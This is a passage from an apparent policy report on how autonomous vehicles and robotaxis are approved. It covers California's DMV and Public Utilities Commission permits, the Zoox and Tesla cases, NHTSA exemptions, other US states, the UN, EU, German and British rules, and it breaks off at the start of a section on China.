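The DMV decides whether a vehicle may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may use it to carry passengers as a transport service. Truck developers do not need the commission's passenger permits. A robotaxi company needs both the commission's ordinary charter carrier permit, which limousine firms also hold, and one of its four permits for autonomous vehicles.

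| Commission's permit | DMV permit required first | Safety driver | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | Yes | No |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | No | No |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | No | Yes |

A company therefore needs deployment permits from both agencies to charge fares, whether or not the car has a safety driver. It could in principle charge for supervised rides before offering driverless ones. For a driverless service, the commission also reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers matters outside the DMV's main concern, such as what happens if a passenger feels threatened, falls ill or cannot find the car.

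An expansion can also need approval from both agencies. In August 2026, the commission approved an expansion of Waymo's passenger service, and Waymo began admitting the public in San Diego the following month. Neither agency's approval substitutes for the other's. The DMV's freeway order that November withdrew access to roads without any action by the commission.

The commission built this system in 2018 and 2020, when few driverless cars carried passengers, and in August 2025 it opened a rulemaking to revise the system. The four permits may therefore be different for a company that plans to launch in California in 2027 or later.

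### Where Zoox and Tesla stopped

Zoox reached the driverless stage but could not move on to charging fares. The testing rules let it carry the public around San Francisco for free, but fares required deployment permits from both the DMV and the commission. The DMV will not permit deployment of a vehicle that departs from the federal safety standards unless the company shows an approved exemption, and until July 2026 Zoox had no exemption that allowed fares. The federal exemption and the two state permits partly depend on one another, so a delay in the exemption postpones the permits.

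The mileage was probably less of an obstacle. The rules do not require the supervised miles to come from the model that will later drive without a safety driver, so Zoox can collect them in its converted Toyotas and then add its robotaxi as a new model.

Tesla has stopped at a much earlier stage. It told the commission that the software in its Bay Area cars needs a human driver, so the state treats the software as driver assistance. Tesla can therefore charge fares there as an ordinary charter carrier, without filing the reports required of robotaxi companies. These trips bring it no closer to a driverless permit, because only autonomous miles driven under a testing permit count, and a company may not charge the public for rides in test vehicles. The millions of miles that Tesla's customers drive with FSD do not count either, because the drivers are not authorized test drivers and the system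 is Level 2.

Twenty Teslas could cover the first 50,000 miles in under a month, so the distance is unlikely to explain the delay. More plausible obstacles are the free rides, the safety case and the data that Tesla would have to give the state. The DMV may also question a company's own account of its technology. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle includes one "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, and staff may consult demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the news media to decide whether a vehicle qualifies. Tesla could prompt such a review if it promotes its Bay Area cars as robotaxis while calling their software driver assistance.

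### Objections to the rules

The DMV published its first draft in April 2025. Carmakers, technology companies, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies came to a hearing in San Francisco that June, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The department revised the draft twice, mostly in response to companies, before adopting it.

One dispute was about how much the safety case had to cover. The draft would have required a "completed" safety case and compliance in each area of safety. The California DMV dropped both terms because companies keep revising a safety case while the vehicle operates, and because no single standard covers everything. An applicant now describes its evidence and names the standards and methods it used, without submitting all the underlying material, which the department called potentially "highly technical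 and voluminous". This is a reasonable limit for a state agency with many applicants, but reviewers see a company's summary of its evidence and will find a weakness only if the summary reveals it or they know what to ask for.

The DMV also dropped a plan to require companies to report material changes to the safety case within ten business days. Commenters had said that "material" was unclear and that constant filings would be a burden. A company now updates its description when it applies for something or when the department asks, so the version on file can become badly out of date in between.

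Outside experts may read a safety case, which could expose trade secrets. The DMV says these experts sign confidentiality agreements and that public records law already protects confidential business information. Companies must submit a redacted copy and justify each redaction. The redacted copy is the only version the public might see, so trade secrets are well protected, but independent researchers may learn little about why the DMV approved a vehicle.

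Another objection is that the mileage figures are arbitrary. The rules contain no calculation that leads to 50,000 or 500,000, and the tenfold difference between cars and trucks is not based on a measured difference in risk. The best defense is that the figures are only a minimum. They keep out companies with almost no experience, and a company that reaches them must still meet the test of unreasonable risk. A round number is also easy to check. But a fixed distance does not reflect how difficult the roads were or what went wrong on them, and a company with a modest fleet can reach it in weeks. The department left itself some room for judgment by also asking for an assessment of the driving data.

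The most important concession was probably the end of disengagement reports. Companies argued that test drivers often take over for routine reasons, and the California DMV agreed that the counts "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a failure that kept the ADS from driving reliably. The old counts were easy to misread, but the new definition centers on a malfunction or degraded performance. If an ADS that is working normally misjudges a cyclist and the test driver brakes, the company might conclude that nothing malfunctioned and leave the event out. Such takeovers reveal the most about driving without a person. The hard-braking reports will not capture them, since they cover only braking by the ADS itself.

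The department also accepted several smaller requests. It dropped individual permits for remote assistants, a list of every route a truck would use, and details of how many people retrieve stranded cars and how quickly. It kept the restriction on trucks on residential streets, citing neighborhoods, school zones and city centers. Transport Topics reported that Kodiak welcomed the rules as clear and said they still preserve oversight.

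None of these revisions could meet the objection of the Teamsters, who want a trained person to stay in the cab of every heavy truck, both for safety and to protect drivers' jobs. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have required this, and the DMV then began work on the present rules (Mishra, 2026). The tenfold mileage and the limits on routes respond to the safety concern, but nothing in the permits addresses jobs, and a safety regulator may not be the right body to do so. The union's lawsuit to repeal the rules creates a risk that truck developers cannot reduce by testing, because a court could strike down the permits after developers have driven most of their million miles.

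## Federal exemptions and other state rules in the United States

California decides whether a car may drive itself on the state's roads, but the federal government sets the standards for building the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces these Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover parts such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and airbags. States register vehicles, write traffic laws and set the conditions for driverless operation. A second federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, regulates how companies operate if their trucks cross state lines.

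No FMVSS yet measures how well an ADS drives. If a car meets every standard, a company can run it without a safety driver and without asking NHTSA, provided the state allows it. Waymo's current cars have steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo has not needed the approval that Zoox had to seek, as TTNews noted. Whether a company needs federal permission before launch can therefore depend on whether its car has manual controls, even if nobody uses them. After launch, NHTSA can investigate any vehicle and demand a recall over a safety defect, even if the vehicle meets every standard.

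### How Zoox came to need an exemption

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. This is quick, but a company's mistake about its own vehicle can go uncorrected for a long time. Zoox told the agency that it had set out to design a robotaxi that complied with every applicable standard, and it certified the vehicle on that basis. NHTSA opened an inquiry and inspected two of the robotaxis. According to the agency's closing summary, it sent Zoox a report in December 2024 listing multiple apparent noncompliances. By then Zoox had been carrying employees on a public road for almost two years.

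Zoox then asked for an exemption instead of redesigning the vehicle. NHTSA granted one in August 2025 and required Zoox to cover or remove every statement that the robotaxi met all the standards.

Tesla faces the same choice with its Cybercab. At the end of July 2026, Carrier Management (2026) reported that Tesla had begun building the car without outlining how it would get regulatory approval. Tesla has charged fares in the Cybercab since September, which requires it either to certify that the car meets every applicable standard or to hold an exemption for commercial use.

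### Two kinds of exemption

Zoox obtained its two exemptions under different sections of the same law. NHTSA can grant a special exemption for seven purposes, including research and demonstrations. A general exemption lets a manufacturer sell vehicles or use them commercially. Until April 2025, NHTSA gave special exemptions only to imported vehicles, which favored companies that built their prototypes abroad. It issued them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

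| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August 4, 2025, to August 4, 2026 | July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028 |
| Fares | No | Yes, with state and local approval |
| Vehicles | Only those on a list, at first no more than 50 at a time | Up to 2,500 a year |
| Process | Application and decision by letter | Published application, public comment, published decision |
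| Main test | The vehicles serve a permitted purpose | The vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards |
| Changes in operation | Permission from NHTSA, which asks for 45 days to respond | A revised operational authorization |

### Free rides under the demonstration exemption

In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions, many of which concerned driving rather than the vehicle's construction. Although the robotaxi can reach 75 miles per hour, it could use only approved routes and areas, on roads with posted limits of up to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The ban on fares also covered indirect payments, such as a delivery subscription.

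Zoox could not operate its vehicles in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or smoke, in winds above 25 miles per hour, or on surfaces hidden by large puddles or leaves. A trained remote assistant had to be attentive at all times and ready to make any vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Zoox could drive vehicles remotely only for short maneuvers, such as recovering a stranded vehicle. It also had to have staff available to go to any vehicle and move it. Children under eight could not ride, and older children needed an adult with them.

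Before it could exceed the limit of 50 vehicles, Zoox had to file a report on a full month of operation, supply certain measurements for August, meet NHTSA and "reasonably" consider the agency's feedback. NHTSA did not disclose which measurements it required because Zoox had asked for confidentiality. The published terms did not require Zoox to achieve any particular result. NHTSA could still stop Zoox from expanding if its vehicles performed poorly, because the agency had kept the power to modify, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion.

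The reporting duties went further than California's in some respects:

- Zoox had one business day to report a crash, a contact likely to cause damage, or an injury.
- It had five business days to report other events that put someone at risk, including traffic citations, unexpected lane departures, and stops of more than two minutes in a travel lane when the vehicle needed outside help to continue.
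- Each month it reported unplanned disengagements, unplanned help from remote assistants, attempts to reach a minimal risk condition, hard braking, and losses of connection longer than 15 seconds.
- It also reported each vehicle's monthly mileage.

The monthly reports therefore covered help from remote assistants that California's definition of an immobilization may miss. NHTSA could see how much the service depended on people and, because it had the mileage, could calculate rates.

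These duties proved useful in June 2026, when the Zoox robotaxi drove into the fire scene in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, the empty vehicle met heavy smoke on June 20 at a scene with no cones around it. It entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote assistant. Zoox notified NHTSA on June 25, within its five-business-day deadline, and spent the next two weeks studying similar events and preparing new software. The report describes no collision, so the general duty to report crashes would probably not have alerted NHTSA to the event.

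### Paid rides under the commercial exemption

A manufacturer can apply for a general exemption on any of four grounds: economic hardship, a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle, or overall safety at least equal to that of vehicles that meet the standards. Zoox applied on the last ground. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March 2026 and invited comments until April 10, including on what conditions it should attach to an exemption.

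TTD (2026), a coalition of transport unions, urged NHTSA to reject Zoox's application because the company had not given enough transparent and verifiable information. If NHTSA granted it, TTD wanted Zoox to keep operational control of its vehicles at all times and to report on its safety workforce. NHTSA granted the exemption but barred Zoox from selling the vehicles to the public. It also required Zoox to keep all its remote operators in the United States and to publish maps of where the vehicles run.

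NHTSA (2026) exempted the Zoox robotaxi from parts of eight standards. Several were written for human drivers, such as those on windshield wiping and defrosting and on rear visibility. The comparison behind the exemption is mainly about the vehicle. It can show that passengers are as well protected and that the brakes stop the vehicle as well as a pedal-operated system would, but not that the ADS will detect a cyclist. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, made this distinction when he told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted assurance about how the ADS would drive.

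The exemption allows Zoox to build up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, and each vehicle remains subject to the exemption's terms for the rest of its life. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains that the annual limit counts vehicles made for paid transport as well as vehicles sold. If Zoox files a valid renewal application by June 1, 2028, at least 60 days before the exemption ends, the exemption stays in force until NHTSA decides on the application.

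The law sets the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, which is not based on an estimate of how many robotaxis NHTSA can supervise. The limit leaves plenty of room for Zoox's small fleet but would be a serious obstacle to Waymo's target of 20,000 cars if Waymo chose a vehicle that needed an exemption.

Exemptions previously covered only vehicles built after the exemption took effect, so a company with a demonstration fleet might have had to build new robotaxis before it could charge passengers. In July 2026, NHTSA issued an interim rule that lets its administrator include vehicles built earlier (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

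### Operational authorizations

In the past, when NHTSA attached terms to a general exemption, it set them once for the life of the vehicles. Fixed terms suited a car with an unusual bumper better than a robotaxi whose software and service area change every few months. NHTSA (2025) told manufacturers in June that writing fixed terms for such vehicles was difficult and slow, and that it would take a more flexible approach.

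NHTSA now splits its decision into an exemption and an operational authorization. The exemption lets the vehicle depart from certain standards, on the permanent condition that NHTSA oversees how it operates. The authorization sets out where and how the vehicle may run. NHTSA issues the first authorization together with the exemption. To add a city or a capability, the company requests a revised authorization and doesn't need a new exemption.

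*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the conditions for Zoox. As before, the vehicles may not run in adverse weather, and trained remote assistants must be available at all times. Children under eight may now ride if accompanied. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. It must also send monthly reports on events such as disengagements, lane departures and moving-violation citations, and separate incident reports. It must be able to stop its whole fleet if NHTSA orders it to because of an imminent safety risk.

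The duty to disclose software releases partly fills a gap in California's rules, which do not require an amendment for new software alone. The fleet-wide stop is meant for faults that every vehicle shares.

NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. Terminating the exemption is harder because the agency must publish a notice and find either that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Anyone may petition for termination. Through the authorization, NHTSA can restrict the service quickly and leave the exemption in place while Zoox fixes the problem.

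NHTSA can widen the service just as easily. It plans to publish authorizations as it issues them, but its guidance provides for public comment only on the exemption. TTD could object to the original application, for example, but would have no set opportunity to do so before NHTSA allowed driving in snow. The agency says it will seek the applicant's views on the conditions before it grants an exemption. Frequent small expansions would be impractical if each needed months of consultation, but NHTSA could reduce the imbalance between applicants and the public by publishing the data behind every expansion.

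### Crash reports from everyone else

For vehicles without an exemption, NHTSA relies largely on the Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes that involve an ADS or a Level 2 system. Before the order, NHTSA learned of these crashes from news reports, the police, or companies that chose to report them.

NHTSA amended the order for the third time in April 2025, effective June 16. It stopped requiring reports of types of crash that had rarely led to follow-up. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and no longer asked for monthly reports from companies that had no crashes. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its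 inquiries with the companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

These results suggest that the order is useful for alerting regulators to possible problems. It is less useful for measuring safety because it does not fill the gap in most companies' mileage data. PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* also cites the IIHS's criticism that there is no clear standard for which incidents companies must include. The 517 crashes therefore cannot show whether automated vehicles crash often, or which company's vehicles crash most. NHTSA required mileage from Zoox under the demonstration exemption, so asking larger fleets for it would be a modest step. The rule the agency is preparing to make crash reporting permanent would be a natural place to add this requirement.

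The order also does not cover incidents without a crash. These can still do serious harm, for example if a car parks across a fire station's driveway. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

### Changing the standards

NHTSA wants to make most exemptions of this kind unnecessary by rewriting the standards. Its proposals would, for instance, excuse vehicles without manual controls from the rules on windshield wipers. The table shows the progress of this work by the end of July 2026 for the eight standards in the Zoox exemption.

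| Standard | Change to the standard |
|---|---|
| 103, windshield defrosting | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 104, windshield wiping | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 135, brakes | Proposed in June 2026 |
| 108, lamps | Planned |
| 111, rear visibility | Planned |
| 201, interior impact | Planned, for sun visors and warning labels |
| 208, crash protection | Planned, for sun visors and warning labels |
| 205, glazing | Not among the changes announced |

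NHTSA has also proposed changes to the standards on gear displays and tire labels, and plans to change those on controls and electronic stability control. A vehicle like Zoox's could still need an exemption for its windows unless the agency also changes the glazing standard.

NHTSA can attach an operational authorization only to an exemption. If Zoox no longer needed an exemption, the agency would lose its control over the company's weather limits, remote staff and expansion. That would at least treat Zoox the same as Waymo, but the federal government would have given up its only advance control over how any robotaxi drives, unless it had already put another in place.

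The intended replacement is a standard for the driving itself. On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for ADSs, which would become one or more new FMVSS. In July it added a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to gather data and speed up the work. According to Baker Donelson, Zoox's monthly reports are also meant to supply data for this effort.

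Such a standard is difficult to write because, by law, it must be practicable, and both the requirement and its test must be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine whether its own vehicle passes. Engineers can measure stopping distance objectively, but "drives like a careful and competent human" is not objective enough. Neither is a safety case, because someone has to judge the argument, although the UN regulation that the United States supported in June 2026 requires one. Fixed driving tests would be objective, but companies could tune their software to them, and passing would reveal little about how a vehicle handles rare events.

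Morrison expects the first standards before the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The consortium's three years would run past that date, so NHTSA would have to act on partial results or accept a delay. Other attempts at federal control over driving have made little progress. NHTSA (2024) proposed a program, AV STEP, that would include independent assessments of companies' safety processes, and Baker Donelson says the efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

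### Texas, Arizona and Nevada

Most of the pressure to prove that an ADS drives well therefore comes from the states, though some apply very little before launch. Texas, Arizona and Nevada mostly ask a company to declare that its vehicles are fit for the road, while California asks it to explain why they are fit.

| State | What the company files | Who receives it | What can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
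| California | Safety case, mileage, incident data and operating plans | DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Refusal, restriction, suspension or revocation of a permit |
| Texas | A statement of compliance and a plan for first responders | Texas Department of Motor Vehicles and Department of Public Safety | Restriction, suspension or revocation if the service endangers the public |
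| Arizona | A statement of compliance and a plan for police, plus a ride-hailing permit for fares | Arizona Department of Transportation | A state order, or loss of registration or permit |
| Nevada | The company's own certification and proof of financial cover, plus a separate permit for fares | Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles and Nevada Transportation Authority | Suspension or revocation of a certificate or permit |

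**Texas.** Until 2026 a company could start a driverless service in Texas without a state permit specifically for automated vehicles. A 2017 law required the vehicle to be registered and insured, meet federal standards, carry a recording device, and be able to obey traffic laws. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. Aurora and Tesla launched under this system.

In 2025 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires an authorization for commercial driverless operation. The state began enforcing it in late May 2026. To get the authorization, a company states that its vehicles meet the earlier conditions and can reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. It also supplies a plan that tells first responders how to recognize, approach and move a vehicle. The authorization does not expire, and the law does not require a minimum mileage, a safety case or a driving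 test.

The larger change is that the department can now restrict, suspend or revoke a particular company's authorization when the company does not comply and its vehicles endanger the public. The new system also produced the public counts of Tesla's Texas fleet, although these do not measure how safely the cars drove.

**Arizona.** Under a 2021 law, a company that plans to operate without a driver must send the state a written statement, similar to the one Texas requires, and a plan for dealing with the police. To charge fares, it also needs the kind of permit that Uber and Lyft hold. Waymo built its first driverless service under Arizona's light rules, so a company that starts in a state with light rules is not necessarily careless.

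Arizona also shows how a state with a low barrier to entry can respond after serious harm. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe. Eight days later, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests in the state. The response was fast, but it came only after a death revealed weaknesses that a review of Uber's safety driver program might have found.

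**Nevada.** In 2011 Nevada became the first state to pass a law on autonomous vehicles. To test there, a company must show that it can cover $5 million in damages, as in California, but it largely certifies its own vehicles. A company that carries passengers for payment also needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority. Zoox therefore needed this permit as well as its federal exemption to charge for rides in Las Vegas.

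None of these states lets a company avoid the federal standards. A company that tells Texas its vehicles comply with federal law must have vehicles that meet the FMVSS or are covered by an exemption. But a Texas authorization is very weak evidence that an ADS drives safely, because companies with safe and unsafe systems can make the same statement. A California permit is better evidence, but by less than the amount of paperwork suggests, because California's reviewers also rely mostly on what the company has written.

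A federal driving standard could narrow these differences. Once a federal safety standard is in force, federal law bars states from keeping a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. States could still control registration, insurance, traffic law and passenger services. But California might have to give up part of its review of how well an ADS drives, and companies could challenge the rest in court. NHTSA has said it wants a single national standard to replace the present "patchwork". If that standard consists of a few objective tests, companies could face less scrutiny than they do now in California and hardly any more in Texas.

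## Approval in Europe, Britain, China and Japan

In Europe, Britain, China and Japan, unlike in the United States, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before a company can sell it or put it into ordinary service. This type approval covers only the vehicle, so a robotaxi company usually also needs permission, often from other authorities, to use particular roads and to charge fares.

### The UN rules of June 2026

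On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, adopted common requirements for automated driving systems. Carmakers had feared that one country might block a vehicle developed for another, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The requirements take two legal forms, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country may write into its own law. A country that cannot do so need only explain why in writing,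 according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Both texts cover Level 3 and above. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) describes how they distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from features that do not, which puts Levels 4 and 5 in the same group. The UN regulation applies to cars, buses, trucks and small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' collection of the forum's documents, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

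The assessment has four parts:

1. **Safety management.** The manufacturer sets out how it manages safety from development until the vehicle leaves service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check this system periodically.
2. **Safety case.** The manufacturer describes the ODD and argues, with evidence, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk there.
3. **Tests.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible, and the authority can demand demonstrations or further tests.
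4. **Monitoring in service.** After launch, the manufacturer collects data, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authority. The vehicle must also record safety-related events.

In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley reports that the draft contains no numerical performance requirements. One clause, for example, reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The overall standard is a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal for the official guidance would let manufacturers apply this standard using a model of a reference driver, a set of expected behaviors, or both, without presuming that any approach is better. Both Waymo's NIEON model and a scored list of driving behaviors could therefore qualify.

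This flexibility lets an authority examine dangers that no fixed test covers, but it could also lead two authorities to judge the same evidence differently. Because countries recognize one another's approvals, a lenient decision in one could put a weak ADS on roads in many others. The forum set up workshops in October 2026 where authorities and companies can compare how they apply the rules, which should reduce these differences but cannot remove them.

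No vehicle has been approved under Regulation 185 yet. The official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from July 30 to object. Unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, the regulation will take effect around January 30, 2027. A country may also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gave an earlier expected date, about a month after its publication.

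### What the UN rules leave to national law

The UN rules do not settle where a vehicle may operate, whether its owner may charge fares, or who compensates crash victims. The international carmakers' association, OICA, welcomed the drafts but asked for more harmonization of the rules on using these vehicles.

Differences in national traffic law complicate approvals that cover several countries. A German authority can judge whether an ADS follows German law, but it may know little about Japanese junctions. Under one proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority would notify the other countries covered by an approval at least 30 days before granting it. OICA and the European suppliers' association, CLEPA, oppose compulsory notice and would instead share safety documents and a list of the countries whose rules the vehicle meets. A month's notice seems a small burden, given that the receiving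 country knows its own roads best and would otherwise have to object after the approval.

The forum has also begun a second phase of work on gaps in the text. Papers from October, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), raise several problems:

- Britain found requirements with no matching instructions for assessing them, and instructions with no matching requirement.
- Britain also suggested considering rules for how an ADS should behave when it expects remote help and none arrives.
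- Japan asked how to assess systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Engineers may be unable to reproduce such a system's decision or trace the cause of a crash.
- Britain examined whether a supplier could have its ADS approved separately from any vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments, but could leave it unclear who is legally responsible.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the rules the start of an evolving framework and cautioned against treating them as proof that the technology works.

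### European Union

The EU has had its own approval procedure for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves. A private car that could drive itself anywhere fits none of these categories.

1. The manufacturer applies to a national approval authority in one member state. It submits the ODD, the safety concept, its test results and an operating manual, and declares that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk.
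2. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits the safety management system, makes spot checks and tests the most relevant traffic scenarios. It also checks the credibility of the simulations.
3. If the authority is satisfied, it approves the ADS. The vehicle as a whole needs approval too.
4. Each member state decides whether and how the vehicle may operate on its roads and in local transport services.
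5. The manufacturer reports on safety in service and remains responsible for the ADS throughout its life.

The regulation also bars remote staff from driving the vehicle, but they can confirm a maneuver that it proposes while it is stationary, or request a minimal risk maneuver.

**Numbers for particular scenarios.** Unlike the UN texts, the EU regulation contains some numerical tests. Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in front of the automated one. Let v be the difference in speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time it takes to build up to full force. Time to collision is the gap divided by v. The ADS must avoid a crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is greater than:

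v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

The first term is the time needed to eliminate the speed difference by braking, and the other two allow for the delay and the build-up. When passengers are seated and belted, the regulation uses 6 m/s² for β, 0.1 seconds for ρ and 0.3 seconds for τ. If the other vehicle is 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) slower, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15, or 1.64 seconds. With less time, the ADS may be unable to avoid the crash and must then reduce its severity. If passengers are standing or unbelted, β falls to 2.4 m/s² because hard braking could throw them over, and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds. The duty to avoid the crash applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

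The pedestrian tests are much stricter when the ADS can see the person. At up to 60 km/h, it must avoid anyone who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If the pedestrian is hidden, it only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, so a car traveling at 50 km/h could pass and still hit someone at 30 km/h. Another clause requires the ADS to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but gives no number. An authority concerned about a car that turns into crosswalks hidden by parked vans would have to rely on that clause and on the safety concept.

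The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. This is close to the comparison with average drivers that Koopman criticizes, although the manufacturer must also consider data on careful, competent drivers where available. A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though the manufacturer may propose a different measure. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this target, which would take a fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day about four and a half years. The authority therefore has to approve the vehicle on other evidence.

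Driverless vehicles in the EU depend on a scheme for small production runs, because they cannot meet every rule written for ordinary cars. The scheme allows up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year across the EU. A company with one vehicle type would need almost three years to match Waymo's current American fleet of about 4,000. The limit allows pilots in several cities, but it could slow Baidu and Lyft's larger plans for Europe.

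In 2022 the European Commission planned to write the requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. The first exception to the production limit came in March 2026 and covers only automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after its driver gets out. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with anyone or anything that enters their path. The regulation took effect on March 24, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

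The EU may lift the limit for robotaxis in a similar way. The Commission was able to lift it for parking because UN rules on steering and brakes had changed enough for those cars to qualify for ordinary approval. In June, the UN forum amended about 90 more regulations, partly to accommodate vehicles without driver's controls, but the EU still has to lift its own limit for these vehicles.

### Germany

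Germany passed its own law on driverless vehicles in 2021 and added detailed rules in 2022. A company needs three decisions:

1. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit for the vehicle. The manufacturer must show that it can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition without a driver.
2. The authority responsible for the roads approves the operating area. It considers whether the vehicle can handle those roads and whether the service would make traffic less safe or hold it up. For most roads, this is a state or local decision.
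3. The registration office registers the vehicle for use in that area.

Germany approves the vehicle and its operating area separately. Approval from another EU country can cover the vehicle but not the area. A company can therefore add a city without having the whole vehicle assessed again, and local officials can refuse a dangerous route without rejecting the vehicle, but the company may have to satisfy many local authorities.

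The registered keeper, usually the company that runs the service, must maintain the vehicle and appoint a technical supervisor. The supervisor must be able to switch off the ADS and approve maneuvers it proposes, but does not have to watch each vehicle constantly. After a crash, the keeper is liable even if it did nothing wrong, and its insurer pays. For driverless vehicles, the law doubles the usual caps on this liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The keeper or insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

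Approval before launch helped Bosch and Mercedes-Benz. In 2019 they received special permission to run a driverless parking system in a museum garage in Stuttgart. Germany's 2021 law gave them a regular route to commercial use, and in late 2022 the federal authority approved their system for a garage at Stuttgart Airport. The approval covered only that garage, and the EU rules for large-scale production of cars with such systems came more than three years later.

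### Britain

In Britain, a company can already test an automated vehicle without a special permit if a safety driver, on board or remote, can take control and the vehicle is insured and legal to use. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds two stages, which the government is introducing at different times.

Passenger permits allow early taxi-like and bus-like services, including paid services with no safety driver. In June 2025, the government brought this part of the Act forward and planned for pilots from spring 2026. The transport secretary, or in some cases the Scottish or Welsh government, grants a permit for up to five years, which names the area, the vehicles and any conditions. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Permit holders must publish reports on their services, including how they serve older and disabled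 passengers.

**Full authorization.** The government plans to have the rest of the Act working in the second half of 2027. A company will then go through these steps:

1. It obtains the usual technical approval for the vehicle.
2. It applies to the transport secretary for authorization of the vehicle as self-driving, and names a company that will answer for how it drives.
3. If the vehicle will travel with nobody on board responsible for it, the company running the service obtains an operator's license.

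The transport secretary must judge vehicles against a statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The imagined robotaxi fleet that injures fewer people in total but more pedestrians would probably meet the second aim but fail the first. Britain therefore does not rely on averages alone, but officials still have to decide what a careful driver would have done.

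When an authorized vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drove. The authorized company can instead be fined or lose its authorization, and people who mislead the government about safety can go to prison. A pilot that runs only on a passenger permit does not appear to be covered by this insurance rule, so a victim may have to prove negligence.

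Britain's approvals may be part of the reason Baidu does not expect driverless tests in London before 2027. But Baidu also has to adapt its ADS to British roads, and the timetable alone does not show which is slowing it.

### China

China has national rules for testing, issued in 2021, but cities grant most of the permits. A robotaxi company usually passes through three stages:

1. **Road testing.** The company first tests the vehicle on a closed site. It then obtains a city permit and temporary plates, keeps a safety driver on board and insures each vehicle for at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000).
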